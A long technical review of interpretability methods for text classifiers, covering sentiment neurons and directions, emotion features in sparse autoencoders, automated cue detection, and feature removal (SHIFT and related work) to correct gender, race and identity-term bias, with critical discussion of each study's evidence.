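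Statistical corrections don't solve this problem. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a language model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked SAE features with a test of statistical importance and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. They chose this example afterwards, but their broader results agree with it. On new prompts, removing sets of features chosen by gradient-based attribution had larger effects than removing sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights.

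A developer can therefore use the error ranking to find candidates, then remove each one on the misclassified texts and count how many labels become correct. With many candidates, luck is again a problem, because some removals will happen to fix a few labels. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a test for this. The test accumulates evidence from paired runs with and without each feature, and it limits the false discovery rate under any dependence among the features. Researchers can stop collecting data at any time without increasing the risk of a false finding.

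## What sentiment classifiers use: removing features and editing text

Suppose a travel site's classifier labels the review "Nothing about our stay was disappointing" as negative. A developer might find a feature for disappointment that is active on the last word. The feature correctly detects the word's meaning, but the label is wrong because the sentence negates that word. The developer can investigate by removing the feature from the activations and rerunning the classifier, or by editing the review to remove the word. Researchers have used both methods on sentiment classifiers, sometimes with very different results.

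### The sentiment neuron

An early candidate for a sentiment feature was a single neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels, to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character). The model was a recurrent network, which reads from left to right and keeps a running summary of the text in a fixed set of neurons, in this case 4,096. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the summary at the end of each text and found that one neuron corresponded directly to sentiment.

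On full-length IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that one unit gave an accuracy of 92.30%, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost all the model's information about sentiment. They also fixed the unit's value while the model generated reviews. With the unit set to positive, the model produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and with it set to negative, the model produced complaints about wasted money. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences.

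Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained classifiers on the same model's units with and without the sentiment neuron. These are their accuracies on four sets of reviews:

| Units used | Film sentences (SST) | Short film reviews | Product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
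| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Deleting the neuron lowered performance by less than one percentage point on every dataset, so a good classifier doesn't need it. The comparison in the 2017 paper could not have shown this, because if many units carry the same information, adding the rest to one good unit improves the classifier little, even though they could replace that unit. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most of them did better on the film sentences than the sentiment neuron alone.

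However, they retrained the classifier after each deletion, so it could use other units instead. Their result shows that the other units hold enough information about sentiment to build a good classifier, but it doesn't show that the original classifier made no use of the neuron. To test that, they would have had to delete the neuron and leave the classifier's weights as they were.

They also found that the classifier with all the units is sensitive to the last word of a short text, which affects reviews like the one about the hotel stay. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every film sentence cut its accuracy from 92% to 52%, and adding "Terrible" cut it to 72%. A classifier that used the average of the model's summaries over the whole text, instead of the last one, stayed at about 89% in both cases. One extra word hardly mattered for the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies reduced accuracy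 to between 50% and 53%. A person might also hesitate over a glowing sentence that ends in "Terrible", so not every changed label is clearly a mistake. Still, a classifier this sensitive would probably have trouble with a review that ends in "disappointing".

### A direction for sentiment

Later work turned to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and looked for sentiment in directions instead of single neurons. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and the Pythia models. They wrote short film reviews from the template "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb]ed it", using either two positive words or two negative ones. They then recorded the activations on the adjectives and looked for a direction that separated the positive reviews from the negative.

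The researchers tried five ways of finding a sentiment direction in the model's activations. The first subtracted the average activation on negative text from the average on positive text, and the second trained a linear probe. Two more, a clustering method and principal component analysis, used no labels. The fifth, distributed alignment search, trained a direction so that changing the activations along it would change the model's answer as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02.

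To test whether the models use the direction, the researchers took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and transferred only the sentiment from one to the other. If *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the changed activations are

$$x' = x + \big((x_{other} - x) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

This leaves everything orthogonal to *v* unchanged. On the template reviews, the direction from distributed alignment search reversed the model's answer every time. On 460 pairs of real phrases from film reviews, it did so 53.5% of the time, compared with 12% to 17% for the other four directions and 0.6% for a random direction. These figures are for the best layer in one Pythia model and cover only phrases that the model had originally classified correctly. The similar-looking directions therefore had quite different effects on real text, and a developer who relied on a linear probe would have underestimated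 how much a single direction can affect the model's answers.

Tigges and colleagues also removed the direction while a model classified film reviews, a task it had not been trained for. The model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. If a model started at 100% on a test where guessing gives 50%, that loss would bring it down to 62%. The direction is far more important to this classification than the sentiment neuron was to the 2019 classifiers, which could learn to use other features instead.

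### Sentiment stored at commas

Nearly half of that loss came from commas. When the researchers removed the sentiment direction only at commas, the model lost 36% of its accuracy above chance, equivalent to a fall from 100% to 82%. Because commas have no sentiment of their own, the researchers conclude that the model summarizes a phrase's sentiment at a token that follows it and later uses that summary.

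Tigges and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small classifies the template reviews and found that it relies mostly on nine attention heads. Some heads pick up the sentiment of the adjective and the verb and write it to the word "movie" near the end of the prompt. Other heads then read from all three words to produce the answer. The researchers compare intermediate tokens, such as "movie" and commas, to the special token that BERT uses to collect information for classification, though nobody designed commas for this purpose. A comma may be a convenient place to store a summary because a left-to-right model has read the whole phrase by then, and later tokens can look up one summary instead of every word.

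If a developer ablates a sentiment feature only where it is most active, on words such as "disappointing", later tokens can still read the summary stored at the next comma. The label might not change, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the classifier didn't use the feature. An explanation that highlights only emotional words would also miss the comma's role.

A word's sentiment also changes from layer to layer. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples of negation, including "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". In the first layer of GPT-2 small, "fail" and "doubt" looked negative, as they do on their own. By the tenth layer, the sentiment on the negated word had reversed in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method used to find the sentiment direction.

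In the hotel review, an early disappointment feature and a later sentiment feature could disagree without either being faulty, because the early one represents the word alone and the later one represents it in context. The classifier might have made its mistake because it failed to reverse the word's sentiment, or because it relied too much on the early feature. But 27 short examples, some of them stock phrases, aren't enough to show how often even a small model misses a longer or less familiar negation.

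Other studies suggest some caution about treating sentiment as one direction at one place in the model. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) trained probes on Meta's LLaMA models and found that information about positive and negative sentiment was most concentrated in the middle layers, and that the last token was not always the most informative. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026), Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues tested a method that scores texts by their position along a sentiment direction. The method worked across different settings, but they concluded that its assumption that sentiment lies along a straight line is only approximately true.

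### Emotion features across the layers

A single direction from negative to positive can't distinguish anger from sadness. *From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study how three language models (two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one version of Llama 3.1) recognise six emotions. Each model was given 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions. Each prompt ended with "the emotion implied is:", and the model's answer was the emotion word, out of the six, with the highest score.

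The researchers recorded which SAE features were most active in each layer at the last token of the prompt. They grouped the features' published descriptions into 82 topics and had GPT-4o-mini sort the topics into syntax, concepts and emotions. In all three models, syntax features appeared first, then features for situations and subjects, then features for emotions.

Shu and colleagues use this order to reinterpret earlier probe results. They argue that a probe that detects emotion in the middle layers may be responding to situations that tend to go with an emotion, while more direct emotion features appear later. That is plausible, since a probe could learn to predict sadness from mentions of funerals. However, they examined only the last token, which comes after the whole text. The comma experiments suggest that a model can compute a phrase's sentiment at an earlier token and move it to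 the end later. Emotion features might therefore be active on the text itself several layers before they appear at the end of the prompt.

The researchers then switched off features one at a time and measured the change in the score of the correct emotion. They kept the 5% with the largest effects in the emotion phase, then traced back to the earlier features that influenced them. This left 105 features in Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model. Of these, 28 came from the first two phases. Twenty-two of the 28 affected more than four of the six emotions, and most of those 22 concerned syntax. In the last phase, some features affected several emotions and others mainly affected one.

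Disgust was the weakest case. In Gemma 2 2B, only two features specific to disgust had a sizeable effect on the disgust score, and the features that mattered were described as relating to negative sentiment or emotional turmoil in general. The researchers conclude that the model recognises disgust by combining related concepts. This matters for abuse detectors, where disgust and anger are natural explanations for a flag. If a model has no separate feature for disgust, an explanation that attributes a flag to disgust may be describing negative feeling of any kind.

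The model may also have recognized disgust poorly partly because it didn't connect the information it had with the word "disgust". Its F1 score for disgust, which combines the share of disgust texts it found with the share of its "disgust" answers that were right, was only 0.28. Adding one example of each emotion to the prompt raised the score to 0.61, so the model already had much of the information it needed.

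Shu and colleagues also improved the models by learning a multiplier for each of the influential features. In Gemma 2 2B, only 26 features changed by more than 10%. The F1 score for disgust rose to 0.68, and the average over all six emotions rose from 0.55 to 0.66. The prompt with six examples reached the same average on this data but did worse on three other datasets.

The learned multipliers are easy to inspect, but the features are not always easy to interpret. For example, training amplified one feature by about 32%. Its description is about identity crises and the turmoil caused by society's expectations, but the researchers identify it as related to disgust, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from the description alone.

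### Unwanted links between sentiment and a topic

A classifier can also make errors because it associates a neutral topic with one sentiment. For example, a review shouldn't get a higher score merely because it mentions food. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced BiasLens, a method for detecting such links inside a language model without labelled reviews.

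To represent food, BiasLens uses 150 sentences about food written by GPT-4o and 150 random sentences from the web. From these it computes a concept activation vector (CAV), the kind of direction used in TCAV, at every layer. It then gives the model a neutral opening such as "From the moment I arrived" and pushes the activations along the CAV in each layer until a linear classifier is 99.9% sure that the text is about food. An SAE encodes the last layer's activations with and without the push, and the difference between the two (after scaling) becomes the vector for food, $C_{food}$. The method does the same for "positive" and "negative", and the bias score is

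$$\left|\cos(C_{food}, C_{pos}) - \cos(C_{food}, C_{neg})\right|$$

If food had a similarity of 0.40 with "positive" and 0.25 with "negative", the score would be 0.15. Swapping the two similarities would give the same score, so you can't tell from the score alone which sentiment the topic is closer to.

The researchers compared these scores with the models' behaviour on real reviews of restaurants and films. They ranked six topics (food, service, price, music, comedy and acting) by BiasLens and by four measures based on the models' answers, and calculated the correlation between the rankings:

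| Measure of behaviour | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in F1 score | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in the share of positive reviews recognised | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Sensitivity to a change in sentiment wording | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Difference in the spread of sentiment scores | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The paper's abstract reports strong agreement, with correlations above 0.85, but only four of these twelve figures exceed 0.85. On Llama, one measure ranked the topics in the same order as BiasLens, and another ranked them in almost the opposite order. The four measures of behaviour also disagree with one another, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that BiasLens is wrong. With six topics, swapping two adjacent topics in a ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.94.

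The scores may also depend on the opening sentence, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They used a different opening for each model, chosen partly because it responded well to the push. Even a stable score would show only that two concepts are close together in the model's activations. Finding out whether the classifier gives a mediocre restaurant a better label because the review mentions food requires looking at labels.

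An older study, *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018), tested outputs. It ran 8,640 short sentences, written to reveal differences in how systems treat genders and races, through 219 systems from a research competition. Several systems consistently gave slightly higher scores for one gender or one race. The study showed that gender or race affected the labels, which BiasLens can't do, but it couldn't show what inside the systems caused the difference.

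### Editing the text

Testing a classifier by changing its input text requires no access to activations. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process, from finding possible cues to checking whether a classifier uses them.

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a rule that a computer can run, such as "the text contains *never*, *no* or *not*".
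2. A statistical test checks whether each rule goes with a label more often than chance would explain, with a correction for the number of rules tested. Rules that pass must pass again on separate data, and the ten best go forward.
3. A screening step looks at texts where the cue is present but points to the wrong label. A cue goes forward if the classifier chooses that label more often there than on texts without the cue.
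4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model checks the label.

The classifier counts as using a cue if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by at least 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant. A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

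Ravuru and Srivastava first tried this on natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had found that such classifiers treat word overlap as a sign of implication, and negation as a sign of contradiction. UNMASK recovered both cues. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, although both had learned from the same data. A cue's correlation with the labels therefore doesn't show that a particular model relies on it.

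The only cue that neither model appeared to use was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. This result is safer to treat as inconclusive, because the test used only 27 edited pairs and had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Removing the cue lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, well over the 3-point minimum. The cue's odds ratio (the odds of the label with the cue divided by the odds without it) was 10, the highest of the ten cues.

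### Cues in a toxicity classifier

On the Civil Comments data, both models used all ten cues. Six of the cues involved names of religious, racial or sexual identity groups, and a seventh covered social issues such as racism and sexism. The other three were frequent use of "you", interjections, and derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the derogatory words had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points.

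Derogatory words are an odd example of a spurious cue, because they are often a good reason to call a comment toxic. GPT-4o selected the patterns to treat as spurious, and the later tests check only whether a pattern correlates with the label and whether the classifier uses it. Someone still has to judge whether a cue is spurious or a relevant signal that the classifier relies on too much. The effects of individual cues are also uncertain, because the edits removed all the cues found in a comment at once. When the researchers removed one cue at a time, the effect of interjections on BERT was no longer significant.

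The same rules can help correct a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to choose training examples in which each cue appears equally often with each label, then retrained only the final layer. They measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. For comparison, they also tried erasing the cues' directions from the activations:

| Worst-group accuracy | BERT | RoBERTa |
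|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Final layer retrained on balanced examples | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Cue directions erased from the activations | 65.4% | 64.6% |

An earlier study had reached 70.1% by retraining the final layer with hand-added identity labels. The automatic rules did about as well without those labels, and BERT's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. When the researchers instead chose cues by counting single words, the ten strongest were all insults, which would not have helped find the bias against identity groups.

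The correction method also matters. With a different method, which trains the classifier alongside a second model that receives only the cues, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% using UNMASK's cues and 69.3% using the single words. Weakening the link between identity and toxicity reduced false positives for all eight identities, but the classifier also missed more toxic comments about all eight.

### No misleading cues in sentiment?

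UNMASK did not find BERT using any cue to classify sentiment. For IMDB reviews and for film sentences, all ten candidate rules concerned words and phrases of praise or criticism, such as "superb" and "terrible". Only eight of the rules on IMDB and five on the sentences had enough examples to test. Removing the words changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 points on the sentences, and none of the changes was significant. These results come from a single training run of one model.

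Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, reasoning that the task measures sentiment words. But if those words are good evidence, a classifier should use them, and removing them should make a difference. The likely explanation is that each edit had to preserve the sentiment. A scathing review is still scathing without the word "terrible", and the average IMDB review has 231 tokens, so other words can convey the same sentiment. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on particular words when the rest of the review supports the same label.

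The hotel review differs because its most emotional word suggests the wrong label. On the inference task, the researchers edited only texts whose correct label matched the cue. If they did the same for sentiment, the edits never tested a review like this one. The screening step, however, covered such reviews, and all eight IMDB rules passed it, according to the paper's appendix. BERT therefore chose the label suggested by a sentiment word more often when that word was present and misleading than when it was absent. The final count of zero doesn't rule out errors on negated or sarcastic reviews.

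By contrast, erasing the same eight cues inside the model lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2% on IMDB and from 91.4% to 79.9% on Yelp reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that the erasure destroyed BERT's broader representation of sentiment, which it also uses for other words. Unlike the edits, which tested whether BERT needs the word "terrible" itself, the erasure tested whether it needs what "terrible" has in common with words like "awful" and "boring".

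### When a correct feature leads to a wrong label

Neither method identifies the fault in the hotel review by itself. Suppose that the classifier has a disappointment feature with activation *D* and a negation feature with activation *N*, and calculates its score for "positive" as

$$s = 0.2 - 2D + k \min(D, N)$$

It labels a review positive if *s* is above zero. The last term lets negation cancel the disappointment, and *k* sets how strongly. In this invented classifier *k* is 1.5, which is too low:

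| Review | *D* | *N* | Score | Score without the disappointment feature | Score if *k* were 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing about our stay was disappointing" | 1 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| "Our stay was disappointing" | 1 | 0 | −1.8 | +0.2 | −1.8 |

Removing the disappointment feature corrects the first label, so an ablation would identify the feature as the cause of the error. But removing it also makes the classifier label the second review positive. The feature was correct in both reviews, and the error comes from how the classifier combines it with negation. A developer would see this only by testing the feature on both sentences.

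The ablation may also cause what Li and Janson call spoofing, because it leaves a negation feature active with nothing to negate, and few real sentences would produce that state. BiasLens has a similar problem, since it pushes activations until a classifier gives the concept a probability close to 1, which could take them well beyond what ordinary text produces.

An edit always gives the model a real text, but it can change several things at once. To remove "disappointing" from the hotel review while keeping the review positive and the negation in place, the developer would have to find another negative word to negate. "Our stay was lovely" removes both the disappointment and the negation, so if the model labeled it correctly, the developer wouldn't know which of them had caused the error. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of a text fixed. They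 also note that UNMASK can't find cues such as tone or topic, which no simple rule can capture.

Sarcasm depends on more than a single word. "Great, another hour in the queue" and "Great, another hour in the pool" both begin with a word of praise, so a feature for praise should respond to both. A developer could compare the two sentences' values along the model's sentiment direction at each layer. If the value for the first sentence never turns negative, the model has probably missed the sarcasm. If it turns negative but the label is still positive, the error more likely arises in a later step. To check, the developer could replace this value with one from a plainly negative review, as Tigges and colleagues did with their pairs, and see whether the label changes. The new value would come from a real text, but its combination with the other activations might still be unusual.

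## Removing features to correct a biased classifier

A developer who finds a feature that causes errors can switch it off permanently. Switching off the disappointment feature in the hotel review would be a mistake, but removing a feature that represents a spurious cue makes more sense. Marks and colleagues introduced a method for this called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

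Most ways of removing a spurious cue require labelled examples in which the cue would predict the wrong label. To stop a classifier from using gender to predict profession, for instance, a developer would need biographies of male nurses and female professors. SHIFT is meant for developers who have no such examples and may not know what the cue is. It relies instead on a person's judgement about features.

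### How SHIFT works

The developer first finds the features that most affect the classifier. Marks and colleagues measure the effect on the loss, $-\log C(y \mid x)$, where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label *y* for the text *x*. They use averaged gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if a feature's activation were zero. They sum these effects over the tokens of each text, average the sums over many texts, and select the features whose average effect exceeds a threshold.

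A person then decides whether each of these features is relevant to the task by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes the language model more likely to produce. The texts can come from any large collection and don't need labels.

Next, the developer sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs. This can also damage the classifier's use of proper evidence, so the developer can, as an optional last step, retrain the final layer on activations from the altered model. The developer can reuse the original biased data in this step. If zeroing the features has removed the cue, the final layer has to learn from whatever else predicts the label.

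### Predicting professions from biographies

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every training example correctly using gender alone. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifiers were linear probes on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

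For Pythia, 67 features exceeded the threshold, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. For Gemma, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. One typical feature promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. These are the results on the balanced test set:

| | Pythia: accuracy | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
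| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no biographies of male nurses or female professors.

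The paper also reports how often the classifier's label matched the person's gender, treating "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. From this we can work out who benefited. Let *a* be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and *b* the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. For the second pair, a label matches gender exactly when it gets the profession wrong, so

$$\text{profession accuracy} = \frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad \text{gender accuracy} = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}$$

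The original Pythia classifier's predictions matched gender 87.4% of the time, which gives an accuracy of *a* = 99.3% on people who fit the stereotype and *b* = 24.5% on people who don't. After SHIFT and retraining, its predictions matched gender 52.0% of the time, which gives *a* = 95.1% and *b* = 91.1%. The correction lowered *a* by about four points and raised *b* by about 67.

To check how good the human judgements were, the researchers also used the balanced labels to pick the 55 Pythia features most responsible for predicting gender, and removed those instead. Accuracy was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9%. Removing 55 neurons chosen in the same way gave an accuracy of only 75.5%, because those neurons carried information about both gender and profession.

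### Deleting words instead

Other researchers later reran the Pythia experiment and objected that the test was too easy. Ten of the 55 removed features came from an SAE on the embeddings, which are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any layer has combined them with their context. A feature there can respond only to the token itself, such as "she". Ablating just those ten features raised accuracy to 85.6%, about 89% of the gain from ablating all 55. Worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 76.0% when all 55 were ablated. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% accuracy and 58.5% worst-group accuracy.

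*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results, with 86% for the embedding features alone and 88% for features from all the layers. It also reports 90% with a single SAE of a newer type at layer 4. Features from a later layer can therefore work, but they aren't necessary for this task.

If a few words carry most of the information about gender, a developer can delete them. The critics removed pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new probe on the biased data. Without an SAE, it reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. They also trained a probe on only the embeddings of a different language model, averaged over each biography. After the same deletion, it reached 92.7% accuracy, so a good classifier for this task hardly needs a language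 model.

The 93.7% figure came from a probe on layer 1. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, word deletion reached only 86.5%. A developer without balanced data could not have known that layer 1 would do better, so the comparison somewhat favors word deletion. Even so, trying another layer takes far less compute than training SAEs.

The critics concluded that tests on Bias in Bios, or any dataset as simple, can't show whether SHIFT is a good method. In a convincing test, SHIFT would have to beat methods that require fewer resources at removing an unwanted signal that a model has to work out from context. They suggested testing it on the models that score chatbot answers during training, because a developer might want to remove such a model's preference for flattery and keep its preference for correct answers.

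Word deletion also requires the developer to know which words to delete. The human review in SHIFT could reveal that gender is the problem, even if deleting words turns out to be the better remedy. But developers can also discover cues without SAEs, as Ravuru and Srivastava did when they found many from the training texts alone.

### Tests on other data

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test for comparing SAEs. They replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added a second dataset of Amazon reviews, in which the two correlated properties are sentiment and product category. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

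$$S = \frac{A_{ablated} - A_{biased}}{A_{balanced} - A_{biased}}$$

Here $A_{biased}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before ablation, $A_{ablated}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{balanced}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the intended property directly. The Pythia results in the table above would give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

They also found that a probe doesn't always learn the expected cue. Their probes relied mostly on gender on Pythia but mostly on profession on Gemma 2 2B, so for Gemma the researchers reversed the test and removed profession features to improve the prediction of gender. Marks and colleagues' probe on the same Gemma model had relied mostly on gender. Changing the batch size, the number of examples processed at once in training, changed how much the Gemma probe relied on each property. A developer therefore has to check which of two correlated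 properties a classifier uses before removing either, even when both predict the training labels perfectly.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this test among its eight measures of SAE quality, which it applies to more than 200 SAEs. In this version, a probe trained to predict the unwanted property replaces the judge. The developer ablates the features that contribute most to that probe, typically 20. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that the biased classifier is not retrained afterwards, so the score measures only the effect of the ablation.

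Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, did best on this test. They generally did better at larger sizes, while most other types did worse. The researchers suspect that larger ordinary SAEs split a general concept into many narrow ones. If an SAE has separate features for "she", for women's first names and for women in medicine, removing a fixed number of features may leave more of the gender information in place.

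Those rankings are now in doubt. Chanin (2026), who helped create the benchmark, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* To have a known right answer, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and an SAE that represented its share of them perfectly. The spurious-cue test ranked this perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test removed 50 features or more, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores of two of four SAEs fell as training went on, even when the test removed the usual ten features. Chanin advises against using the test.

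The audit concerns whether the score identifies good SAEs, so it doesn't contradict the finding that removing features can make a biased probe more accurate. But a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has isolated the unwanted concept. The benchmark also compares SAEs mainly with one another, so it can't show whether deleting words would have worked equally well.

In a related approach, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) removed unwanted directions while fine-tuning a language model, instead of afterwards, and got promising results on other tasks.

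### A cue that remains after word deletion

Hiring decisions are a more realistic test, because a CV can reveal someone's race without naming it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates, using CVs that were identical except for signs of race or gender. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models showed little bias. When the prompts also included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

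Removing names did not solve the problem. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous CVs, at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models again favoured candidates whose college suggested they were Black. A developer could delete the college too, but employers may have good reasons to consider it.

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the activations. They found a direction for race by subtracting the average activations for one group from those for the other, in a separate set of machine-written scenarios, and did the same for gender. If *u* is such a direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, the corrected activations are

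$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose the averages along the race direction are 2 for one group and 6 for the other. The correction moves every candidate to 4, the midpoint. Zero ablation would move them to 0, which is outside the usual range of both groups. In early trials, zero ablation worked for two of the models but severely impaired the Gemma 3 models, some of which stopped giving valid answers.

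Moving to the midpoint reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5% in every test, and usually to less than 1%. It also reduced the bias from college names, although the researchers had found the directions using other signs of race. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

This is better evidence than Bias in Bios that changing activations can correct a bias that deleting obvious words would miss. It doesn't show that SAEs are needed, because the method used directions computed from labelled groups. The researchers also knew in advance to look for race and gender, whereas SHIFT is supposed to work without that knowledge.

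### The cost of hiding group names

A spurious cue can also be part of the legitimate evidence. A group's name doesn't make a post hateful, but a classifier may need the name to detect that an insult is aimed at a protected group. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of removing those names from a classifier's input.

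They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, of which 2,027 were hateful. They then removed 25 identity terms, including "muslim", "black" and "homosexual", from the training and test posts and retrained the model. They measured false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the terms and were presumably harmless.

They compared this with a method that keeps the names but discourages the classifier from relying on them. It estimates a name's importance, $\phi(w)$, by hiding the name and measuring how far the hate score falls, averaged over different versions of the surrounding words. Training then minimises

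$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{labels} + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{labels}$ is the ordinary training loss, the sum covers the group names in the text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the importance is an average over contexts, the classifier can still learn that a name matters in combination with particular words.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment. The table shows the share of hateful Gab posts that each classifier found and the share of articles that it correctly left alone:

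| | Kennedy and colleagues: hate found | Articles correct | Purohit and colleagues: hate found | Articles correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 66.8% | 77.8% | 57.7% | 70.5% |
| Group names removed | 60.1% | 89.8% | 56.0% | 84.4% |
| Importance penalised (α = 0.1) | 69.0% | 83.2% | 66.2% | 74.6% |

In the original study, removing the names cut false alarms from 22% of the articles to 10%, but the classifier missed 40% of the hateful posts instead of 33%. The weak penalty reduced false alarms by less but did not increase the number of missed posts. With a penalty ten times as strong, accuracy on the articles rose to 90.1% and the classifier still found 69.4% of the hateful posts, though more of the Gab posts it flagged were harmless.

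It is uncertain how much removing the names reduces the share of hate a classifier finds. In the original study, that share varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about seven points, and in the repetition it fell by only 1.7 points. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues' classifier found slightly more hate after the names were removed. The benefit of removal also depended on the data, since the Stormfront classifier already got 92% of the articles right and barely improved. In both studies, the Gab classifier found more hate when the names' importance was penalised than when the names were removed.

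### Penalising features during training

In *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar penalty to SAE features. Their classifier is a linear probe on the activations of Mistral-7B, a language model. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on general text, then trained it further on the task data. They used GPT-4o-mini to summarise the ten passages that most activated each feature and to label the feature as relevant or irrelevant. For toxicity, it labelled a feature for requests to find someone's home as relevant and one for the word "According" as irrelevant.

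The method first subtracts the rejected features from each text's activations, giving $x_+$. It then trains the probe's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{labels}(x_+) + \beta \sum_{i} |\theta \cdot w_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of rejected feature *i* and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term discourages the probe from giving weight to those directions even though the features themselves are gone.

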